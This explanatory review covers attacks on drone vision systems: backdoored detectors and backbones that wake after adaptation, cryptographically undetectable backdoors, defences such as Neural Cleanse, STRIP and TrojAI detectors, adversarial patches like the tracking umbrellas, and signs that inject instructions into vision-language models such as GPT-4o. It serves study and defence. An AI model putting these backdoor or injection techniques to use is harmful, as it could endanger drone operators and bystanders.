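Ahmari and colleagues tested still images and don't report any flights controlled by the network. In a closed-loop flight, each classification affects how the aircraft moves, which changes the next image. The pattern looks larger as the drone descends, and vibration may blur it. Landing software might also require the same result from several frames before acting. The 73.3% accuracy on single images therefore can't be converted directly into the probability of a bad landing, which could be higher or lower.

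Trigger size alone can make a large difference. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a 50-pixel trigger fixed in one corner of the image. The trigger worked 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Such a backdoor could stay inactive while the drone is high up and take effect only near the ground, or not at all. Liu and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness, as Dunnett and colleagues had done a few months earlier.

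### Detectors that miss or misname objects

Both groups attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. A backdoor can make a detector give an object the wrong label, miss it, or report one that isn't there. For a landing drone, missing an object is the worst of these errors because that object gets no safety buffer.

Dunnett and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the training process as well as the data. They took trained detectors and continued training them, adding a penalty whenever the network still recognised an object marked with a small blue square. They tried this on everyday photographs and on traffic signs, including photographs of physical signs with a real trigger attached. The table gives their results for making the detectors miss signs. The clean score is mean average precision without any trigger.

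| Detector | Clean score before and after | Vanished, square in a set position | Vanished, square in a random position | Vanished, photographed physical signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5 → 56.4 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 → 54.0 | 95% | 89% | 62% |
| DINO | 59.3 → 53.2 | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 → 57.2 | 93% | 87% | 66% |

The attack is much less effective on physical signs, but a 60% success rate may be enough for an attacker who wants one bad landing. Tampering also lowers the detector's score on clean images by one to six points. A buyer could notice this drop only by knowing the untampered detector's score, which a malicious publisher would have no reason to disclose.

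Attack success rate, too, can mislead when the target is a detector, because a detector can report two classes for the same object. On everyday photographs, an older attack called BadDet made the FCOS detector report the attacker's chosen class for 99% of triggered objects, but FCOS still reported the correct class for 76% of them. A landing program that avoids anything labelled "car" would still have avoided most of those cars. The new method matched the 99% and cut the correct reports to 3%.

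YOLOv5 was an exception. The older attack, which only alters training data, was better at making it misname signs, with an 82% success rate on physical signs against 68% for the new method. This matters for drones, which often use YOLO models, although Dunnett and colleagues say the older attack works only when more than half of the training images are poisoned. They conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to make objects vanish. Their own results are a little less reassuring, since a data-only attack on DINO hid 94% of triggered signs and lowered the model's score on clean images by only three points.

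Liu and colleagues used a mug as the trigger. They photographed it from many angles and pasted it into training images at varying sizes and positions. The detector was DETR, trained on COCO, a set of about 118,000 everyday photographs. They poisoned 30% of the images to cause misnaming and 70% to make objects vanish. Averaged over six attack goals, the mug worked 94.2% of the time in one corner of the image and 91.4% of the time across positions all over it. A conventional trigger, kept in one corner during training, worked 94.4% of the time there but only 20.5% of the time across the image. Misnaming was the hardest goal, with a success rate of around 80% across positions, while making objects vanish succeeded more than 90% of the time.

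The test images were also composites, with the mug pasted in by software, so the result is weaker evidence about the physical world than Dunnett and colleagues' photographed signs, even though the mug is a more natural trigger. Neither group put a camera on a moving aircraft.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker is a malicious provider who trains the detector and publishes it for others to download. Such a provider can poison 70% of the data set because no customer will ever see it, whereas a contractor who alters 30% of a drone maker's images risks discovery. The poisoned training also took less than 1% longer than clean training. A malicious provider is plausible, given how easily strangers have published harmful models on Hugging Face, though those contained malicious code rather than a backdoor in the weights.

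A drone maker would usually fine-tune such a detector before flying it, which might weaken the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40% of triggered signs. A maker would normally use thousands of images and add new classes, which neither group tried. Fine-tuning this way could remove more of the backdoor, or it could activate the backdoor if the provider had planned for it.

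## A backdoor that appears only after the model is adapted

A provider who knows how customers will adapt a model can plant a backdoor that depends on that step. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alters image backbones so that the backdoor has no effect in the downloaded model. It becomes active only after the customer adapts the backbone by a method called prompt learning, and then only for images that contain the trigger.

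Prompt learning is an alternative to fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. The customer leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and trains only the prompt, a border of pixels that software adds to every image before the backbone processes it. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a border 30 pixels wide has about 70,000 adjustable numbers, whereas ResNet50, one of the backbones in the study, has about 25 million weights. The backbone still outputs one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from its original training, and a fixed table translates some of those classes into the customer's, so class 1 might now mean "automobile". One copy of a backbone can serve several tasks this way, each with its own border.

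The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the customer's border exists. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their own border on images similar to those a customer would use. They then retrained the backbone with that border in place so that a small white square in the corner of an image led to a wrong answer of their choice. Including correctly labelled images in the same training run preserved the backbone's accuracy. Two rounds of this process took about 11.5 hours on one data-centre processor for the smallest backbone. The backdoor was active after they trained a new border on other images, as a customer would.

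### Before and after adaptation

The team tested three backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet, on three tasks with ten classes each. The table gives the results for ResNet50. The other two, ResNet18 and BiT-M-RN50, had attack success rates within about one percentage point of ResNet50's on everyday photographs.

| Task | Attack success rate | Same trigger, clean backbone | Accuracy without trigger | Same, clean backbone |
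|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 98.7% | 12.4% | 91.0% | 51.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.2% | 23.0% | 93.2% | 57.9% |
| Satellite images of land use (EuroSAT) | 96.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 75.7% |

The backdoored backbone is much better at the customer's task than the clean one, because the attacker has already trained it on similar images. A customer comparing several downloads would probably choose it. But its ImageNet accuracy fell from about 76% to 72%, a drop that a careful customer could notice by comparing the backbone with the official ResNet50.

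Before adaptation, the attack success rate was 0.10%, the same as for an untampered model. The jump from 0.10% to almost 99% is less dramatic than it looks because the two figures have different baselines. The 0.10% comes from ImageNet, where one test image in 1,000 belongs to the attacker's class anyway, while the 99% comes from tasks with only ten classes. The ImageNet test also used different pictures and omitted the border, so it does not show how the bare backbone would classify a satellite image with the white square on it.

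The attack works less well if the attacker guesses wrongly about the customer's task. Rehearsing on a different set of everyday photographs still gave a success rate of 97.6%. But when Yang and colleagues rehearsed on faces labelled by gender and then adapted the backbone to everyday objects, the trigger worked 79% of the time and the adapted model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly. This is close to guessing, so any customer would have rejected the model. A variant that aims for any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, was more fragile, and its success rate fell to 75% after rehearsal on the different photographs. Yang and colleagues concede that the attack may weaken if the customer doesn't use the translation table that the provider recommends, but they expect customers with little expertise to follow the instructions.

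This is a laboratory result, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. In an earlier paper, *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues built a related backdoor into vision transformers, a newer type of image network. An extra prompt element switches it on. The landing drone's maker fine-tunes its network instead of training a border, so the published attack would not carry over directly. But the maker should not assume that a model that passed its tests when downloaded will behave the same way once adapted.

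### How six defences fared

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on the backbones they had prepared for everyday photographs. Three are designed to detect a backdoor and three to remove one.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Passed all six models as clean |
| ABS | Detection | Passed all six models as clean |
| MNTD | Detection | Caught both BiT-M-RN50 models, missed the four ResNet models |
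| NAD | Removal | Attack success on ResNet50 was 99.1% afterwards |
| CLP | Removal | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Removal | Attack survived, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor's two conditions. Most defences look for odd behaviour when a trigger is present, but this backdoor does nothing without the border. Help Net Security likewise writes that the scanners examined only the dormant model. That explanation fits the removal methods, which were applied to the bare backbone, but not the detection methods. Yang and colleagues ran all three detection methods on the adapted model, with the border in place and the backdoor active. Why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed it there is still unexplained. This is worse for a drone maker than dormancy alone, which would be easy to remedy by scanning again after adaptation.

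### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

The toy landing-pad network, in which the chessboard has a weight of −9, shows why fine-tuning on clean images might not remove a backdoor.

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the feature that the weight multiplies. Clean images don't contain the chessboard trigger, so its feature is zero and the weight on it never changes, however many clean images the maker uses. In a real network, the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, so fine-tuning disturbs it to an extent that has to be measured by experiment.

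In experiments, defences often failed to remove the backdoor. NAD, one of the defences in the table, fine-tunes a copy of the model on 50,000 clean ImageNet images, then trains the original to resemble that copy. It hardly affected the attack on ResNet50. *IU* (2026) describes a backdoor with an invisible trigger and reports that fine-tuning, NAD and a method that also prunes the network mostly lowered the backdoor's success rate by less than five percentage points. Brief fine-tuning also left many of the backdoors in Dunnett and colleagues' sign detectors partly working.

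Backdoors can also pass from a backbone to tasks the attacker never trained it for. Abbasi and colleagues cite BadEncoder, an attack that makes the backbone produce nearly the same features for a triggered image as for images of the attacker's chosen class. Any classifier a customer adds on top then receives misleading features, and training that classifier can't correct them if the backbone stays fixed. The survey also reports that some backdoors planted directly in the weights survive compression. This matters for drones because their makers usually compress a model before installing it.

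None of these experiments closely matches the fine-tuning of the landing drone's network. The drone's maker also can't check whether a backdoor has survived, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

### How detection methods work

Some defences look for an unknown trigger by trying to reconstruct it. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer for almost any image. Most answers need a large pattern. If one needs an unusually small pattern, the model has a shortcut to that answer, which may be a backdoor. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual the smallest pattern is with an anomaly index and flags any model that scores above 2. The adapted BadBone models scored between 1.03 and 1.45. ABS instead stimulates individual neurons to find any that strongly push the model towards one answer, then reconstructs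 a trigger for those neurons. Abbasi and colleagues note that methods of this kind work well against a fixed patch but less well when the trigger differs from image to image.

Trigger reconstruction usually needs a model that outputs predictions, but a backbone on its own outputs only features. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) names DECREE as the first detection method for pretrained encoders, which are backbones of this type.

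Other methods compare the suspect model with models whose history the defender knows. For MNTD, Yang and colleagues trained 200 clean models and 200 backdoored ones, then trained 50 small classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Nearly all of the classifiers flagged the BiT-M-RN50 models, but only one of the 50 flagged the ResNet models whose backdoor produces a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. A related approach looks for statistical differences in the weights, without running the model. Both approaches need example models similar to the suspect one, and most drone makers can't train hundreds of large backbones.

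STRIP, which EASA also mentions, checks each image during use instead of checking the model beforehand. It blends the incoming image with several unrelated clean ones and runs the network on every blend. If a photograph of a road is half covered by a photograph of a forest, the output of a network without a backdoor should become less certain or change. If the road photograph contains a trigger that dominates the network's decision, the answer stays the same whatever the second picture shows. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each output by its entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. A blend with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, while one with 98%, 1% and 1% has about 0.16. STRIP rejects images whose blends have unusually low entropy.

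STRIP suits a network that gives one answer per image and a trigger strong enough to survive blending. A landing network labels every pixel, and a symbol that affects only the road around it might leave most labels in a blend as unstable as usual, so STRIP could miss the trigger. STRIP also runs the network many times for each camera frame, which takes time on a small onboard computer. The invisible trigger described in *IU* got past STRIP in that paper's tests.

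Before an object detector reports its boxes, it generates many overlapping candidates, and a filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that a clean detector's unfiltered candidates contain each class roughly as often as its training data did. Backdoor training disturbs these proportions even on clean images, so a defender can detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

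Their method, DistScan, counts the candidates of each class over a set of clean images and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the proportions with those of the training data. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the training data contained 50% cars, 30% people and 20% trucks, candidates in proportions of 48%, 31% and 21% would give a divergence of about 0.0003 bits, whereas 30%, 30% and 40% would give about 0.04 bits. DistScan flags a detector whose divergence exceeds a threshold.

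DistScan classified 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors with an average accuracy of 97.0%, about 27 percentage points better than the best earlier method that applied. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they were testing. They also covered only attacks that disrupt the whole scene, and a backdoor that hides a single car might shift the proportions much less. The defender also has to know how often each class occurred in the training data, which for a downloaded detector means trusting the publisher's figures.

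### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Starting in 2020, teams built detectors, which evaluators then ran on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that analysing the weights and reconstructing the trigger worked best. Weight analysis is fast and works well on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

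Detectors often learned the peculiarities of a particular test round. Many coped with a new network design but were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as the learning rate. They could also fail on weaker backdoors. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. When evaluators tried these detectors on a small set of models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, detectors did only slightly worse on weaker backdoors.

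Clean models also caused problems for detectors, because some learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can act like backdoors. A drone's landing network, for example, might have learned to treat any flat green surface as lawn, including a pond covered in algae. If a detector flags such a network, the weakness is real, but the flag is not evidence of an attack.

False alarms matter because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose one downloaded backbone in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 97% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones. Only about 3% of the models it flags will have a backdoor. Passing the detector cuts the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 32,000, but only if the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the detector catches 97% of the time.

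A reconstructed trigger could help an engineer who recognises it decide whether an alarm is real. Reese and colleagues describe a method that uses an image generator to make reconstructed triggers clearer. In a survey of 100 people who chose from eight options, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 17% a strawberry and 3% an apple.

The programme's removal methods reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was clean. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's origin as well as testing it before deployment, filtering its inputs and monitoring it in use.

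### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

These failures do not show that a better detector would also fail. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest procedure returns only a classifier, while the malicious one also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which procedure produced a given classifier. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible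 key.

The first construction needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. They make digital signatures possible, the same tool with which a publisher signs a model file. Here the attacker builds the signature check into the model. The model treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature:

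- if the signature is valid for the message, the model gives the attacker's answer;
- otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

In an image, the signature could occupy the least significant digits of the pixel values, where people would not see it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. At a common level of security, this takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A tester who tried a billion images a second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10²⁷. Seeing some triggered images does not help, because a signature for one message does not work for another.

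This construction is black-box undetectable, meaning that a tester who can submit inputs and see answers but can't look inside the model cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it must hold even against someone who can read every weight. The signature check does not achieve this, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that inspecting the weights easily reveals it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built such a backdoor for image classification and found that the check needed considerable extra computing, which an engineer fitting a model onto a drone's small computer might notice.

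For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of network called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Its answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and picks the g's so that each product g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every angle by about half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the answer flips. Without k, the g's look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

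The attacker here runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attestation that a stated script produced the weights from a stated data set would therefore be true but would not reveal the backdoor.

### What follows for a downloaded backbone

The theorem shows that no efficient inspection can guarantee that an arbitrary network from an untrusted provider has no backdoor. Black-box testing can't guarantee this whatever the type of network. A drone maker should be sceptical of a vendor who promises that a scanner can.

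The backdoors attackers actually use may still be detectable. MNTD caught some of the BadBone models, and TrojAI's teams found many other backdoored models. The white-box result also does not cover the Swin backbone in the landing drone, which has many layers and trained weights. Researchers have been closing this gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers, assuming that a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard to find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wide range of networks, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical.

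In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct backdoored networks so close to honest ones statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. Anyone with the key can alter an image heavily while barely changing the network's output. But the first layer must consist of fixed random weights, which ordinary vision backbones don't have. They also point out that, in the 2022 random-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful adversarial examples than the key provides, so that kind of undetectable backdoor gives the attacker little extra power.

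An attacker on the ground would also have difficulty delivering the signature. The network must receive it almost digit for digit, but the drone's camera would capture a painted symbol at an unknown angle and in changing light. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate some disturbance, but nobody seems to have shown this working through a camera. An attacker who can alter the digital image on board would not have this problem, but could probably interfere with the landing more directly.

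How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, much like the landing drone's dishonest contractor. If training on those examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, attack success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

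So a contractor can't hide the trigger rule behind cryptography, but a provider who controls the weights or the random numbers may be able to. The contractor's backdoor may still be hard to find in practice. Kaneko assumes the defender already has examples labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, but a maker who has never seen the painted symbol has none. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

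### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might try to neutralize a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2022. The software runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the trigger is a much smaller change than the noise, the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same average. The defender needs to know roughly how large the trigger can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Noise strong enough to hide a symbol painted across a road would probably also hide much of the road.

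Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic about this method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Averaging helps only if the model is right for most inputs near the given one. A malicious trainer can make it wrong for all of them while barely changing the model's overall accuracy.

Their alternative doesn't run the model on the suspicious input. It builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs without finding out which inputs they get wrong. For example, a program for adding numbers might give wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the method picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then uses it again to add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ is 0.61. Repeating this with 101 different values of u and taking the most common result reduces the error rate to about 1%.

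The same idea works for a model when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one. Each is random on its own, so a model with good average accuracy is probably right about both. The defender then extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. The median of many such estimates is hard for an attacker to influence. The method needs no new training data and works even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable.

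This defence works only if the defender knows how inputs are distributed and the true answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other simple forms, such as a shallow decision tree. In the basic linear method, small errors in the model can also grow in proportion to the number of input values, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. For a landing network, the defender would need a rule that gives the correct label of one aerial photograph from the labels of random others, and nobody has one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the work as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.

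## Attacks on drones whose public model nobody has tampered with

An attacker can download the landing drone's public backbone and use it to search for an adversarial example, such as the printed sheet that makes the network label a parked car as pavement. This is possible even if the backbone contains no backdoor, its publisher is honest and every signature is genuine, and it requires no access to the maker's computers or to anyone in the model supply chain.

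### How small changes to an image add up

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker who has the weights can leave them alone and adjust the image to increase the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), while no pixel changes by more than ε

Here f is the network, x the image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the change to the image. The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. The attacker can use the weights to calculate whether brightening or darkening a given pixel increases the loss. The usual method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, reduces any change larger than ε to ε, and repeats.

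Tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a network's score for "car" were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. A score of 1.5 would fall to −0.5, and the network would no longer recognize the car.

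An attacker who uses a printed sheet can colour it freely but can't change the rest of the scene, and doesn't know the height or angle from which the drone will see it. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) gives a success rate of over 80% for patterns designed this way, but notes that the field has no standard benchmark for drones. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patterns against a YOLO vehicle detector and reports that outdoor conditions can weaken a pattern considerably.

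### What the backbone alone gives an attacker

An attacker with white-box access has all the weights of the drone's network, while one with only black-box access often has to submit 1,000 to 100,000 images to it. An attacker can also design an image on one network and hope that it misleads another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer should be easier when the drone's network is built on a public backbone, because the attacker can start from the same one.

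Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much easier. They built 352 image classifiers on 21 public backbones and compared about 20,000 pairings of an attacker's network with a target. Their simplest attack used only the backbone, B, and ignored whatever the customer had added or retrained:

maximise 1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ))

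The cosine compares the directions of two lists of features, and the attack maximises one minus the cosine. For features (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so this quantity is only 0.04. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the quantity is 1. Once the features point in an entirely different direction, the layers that the customer added receive little correct information.

On average, this attack did almost as well as a white-box attack. It also beat nearly all attacks that used a stand-in network, which the attacker had fine-tuned by guessing how the customer trained theirs. Having the backbone's weights helped the attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the customer's training except the final weights.

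These results probably overstate the danger to a drone. The black-box attack that Arakelyan and colleagues used for comparison had only 10 attempts per image, so beating it is weak evidence. Their success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the classifier would have given without an attack. For one common backbone, average transfer ranged from 68% on a set of 100 everyday classes to 28% on flowers. The team also changed digital images, not physical scenes. Retraining all the weights, as the landing drone's maker does, made the stand-in attacks much weaker, although the backbone attack reportedly still worked well.

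*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar weakness in traffic-sign classifiers built on 11 public backbones. An attack designed without knowledge of the task cut their average accuracy from 70.1% to 14.2%. The attack in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) also disrupted depth estimation and the pixel-by-pixel labelling that a landing system needs. Most such attacks aim only to cause some error, but someone who wants a drone to land on a road needs to cause a particular one. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) addresses this harder problem, again assuming that the attacker has only the public backbone.

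### False steering and collision warnings

DroNet, a small public network, turns each camera image into a steering angle and a probability of collision. Its training images came from cars and bicycles, according to *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019). *Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2021) gives the rule that sets the drone's speed from the collision probability p:

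new speed = (1 − α) × old speed + α × (1 − p) × top speed

The number α, between 0 and 1, smooths the motion. A drone hovering in front of a wall, with p = 1, stays where it is. If α = 0.5, the top speed is 4 metres per second and an attacker pushes p to 0 for three images, the drone reaches 2, 3 and then 3.5 metres per second. If the attack affects only the first image, the drone's speed falls from 2 to 1 and then 0.5, so an attacker usually has to mislead the network on several images in a row.

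Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, attacked the public DroNet weights using recorded images, without flying a drone. They assumed an attacker who can alter the camera's images as they travel over Wi-Fi. Marcello (2025), in a slide summary with the same title, reports that the attack changed the network's outputs by at least 0.25 in 99.9% of cases and by at least 1.0 in 89.2%. A change of 1.0 is roughly the difference between a clear path and a certain collision. The attack took about 7.4 seconds per image on a workstation, which is far too slow for live video, while a cruder method took 0.1 seconds.

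The attacks on DroNet were designed to change its output, but not in a chosen direction. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* that such an attack might even improve the drone's flying. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a public network that lets a very small drone called the Crazyflie follow a person. A second drone carried printed patterns into the first drone's view and steered it by changing position. In real flights, the attacking drone led the other away from the person.

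This is the clearest example of the problem, because nobody had tampered with the network and its published weights were enough to design a pattern that worked in the air. But the conditions favoured the attack, since the network's input images were only 160 by 96 pixels and Hanfeld and colleagues had designed the patterns partly using images from their own laboratory.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

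Many consumer drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. A tracking network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that made the network draw the box too small, as if the person had moved away. If the box shrinks to a third of the person's height, a drone that started 12 metres away should approach to about 4 metres.

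The researchers first tested this with public tracking networks on a drone they had built themselves. For safety, the drone did not fly, and someone carried it forward until the tracking box returned to its original size. Against two of the networks, the best umbrellas brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. The tests used the same person and place as the videos used to design the umbrella patterns.

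Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

Nine metres is close enough to catch a drone with a net gun, which the team also demonstrated. Each drone made only ten flights, so the true rate behind a 60% result could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

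Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues had designed it for MixFormer, a public tracker, and its pattern looks like a small standing person. Because the others failed, the drones were not just reacting to an umbrella. They may have mistaken the printed figure for the person they were following. Different trackers could have this weakness even if they share no weights.

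### Signs that a drone reads as instructions

Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and written instructions and answers in words. Such a model can read signs and may follow instructions written on them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's instructions and could try out signs on it beforehand, but did not use its weights.

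In the landing test, the model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. In the tracking test, a sign on an ordinary car made the model mistake it for the police car the drone was looking for. Both tests used computer-generated scenes. The physical test used a small ground vehicle with another vehicle in its way, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the order to drive on. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The landing and tracking figures are for images that the team had not used to design the signs.

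| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking, simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Ground vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Ground vehicle, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In a further simulation, the drone's movements changed what it saw next. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the debris-covered roof diverted it in 92% of runs. No real drone flew in any of these tests.

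The model sometimes detected the danger but did not act on it. In one ground test, GPT-4o identified a possible collision but cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to continue. Better obstacle detection would not have prevented this error, because the model gave the sign more weight than the obstacle.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the weakness was widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the weakness to the large-scale training that teaches these models to connect images with text. This attack wouldn't work on the landing drone's own network, which only labels pixels and can't follow written instructions.

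### One weakness across many drones

Random errors occur at different times and places across a fleet of drones. But a pattern printed on the ground can affect every drone that flies over it and runs the same network, and the attacker does not have to break into any of them.

Drones from a single maker usually run the same network. A public backbone could also expose drones from different makers to the same attack. Suppose five delivery companies fine-tune the same YOLO model on their own images. An attacker could develop one pattern from the public weights and try it on all five fleets, whereas five unrelated networks might require five patterns. Repairs would also be slow, because each company would have to replace or retrain its network and test it again.

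It is unclear how much a shared public backbone helps attackers in practice. Arakelyan et al. and Lei et al. show that one public backbone can expose many classifiers to attack, but only with digital changes to images. Nobody seems to have shown a printed pattern defeating several drone products because they share a backbone. The umbrella worked on products from two companies, but outsiders can't tell whether the products' tracking networks share any weights.

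### Whether secret weights would be safer

Arakelyan and colleagues call for stricter practices in sharing backbones, but public weights also help defenders. Researchers used them to find the weaknesses in DroNet and PULP-Frontnet, and a drone maker can use them to attack its own network before anyone else does.

However, this scrutiny helps less than it does for ordinary software. Developers can usually fix a bug in a program by correcting the faulty lines of code. A network has no such lines, and retraining it on known adversarial examples often leaves it vulnerable to others.

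Keeping the network secret does make attacks harder. By a strict measure that scores each video frame, the umbrella pattern that worked on commercial drones succeeded 42% of the time against MixFormer, the network it was designed for, but only 18% on average against other public trackers. An attacker who doesn't know the network may need many attempts, and a failed attempt may attract attention.

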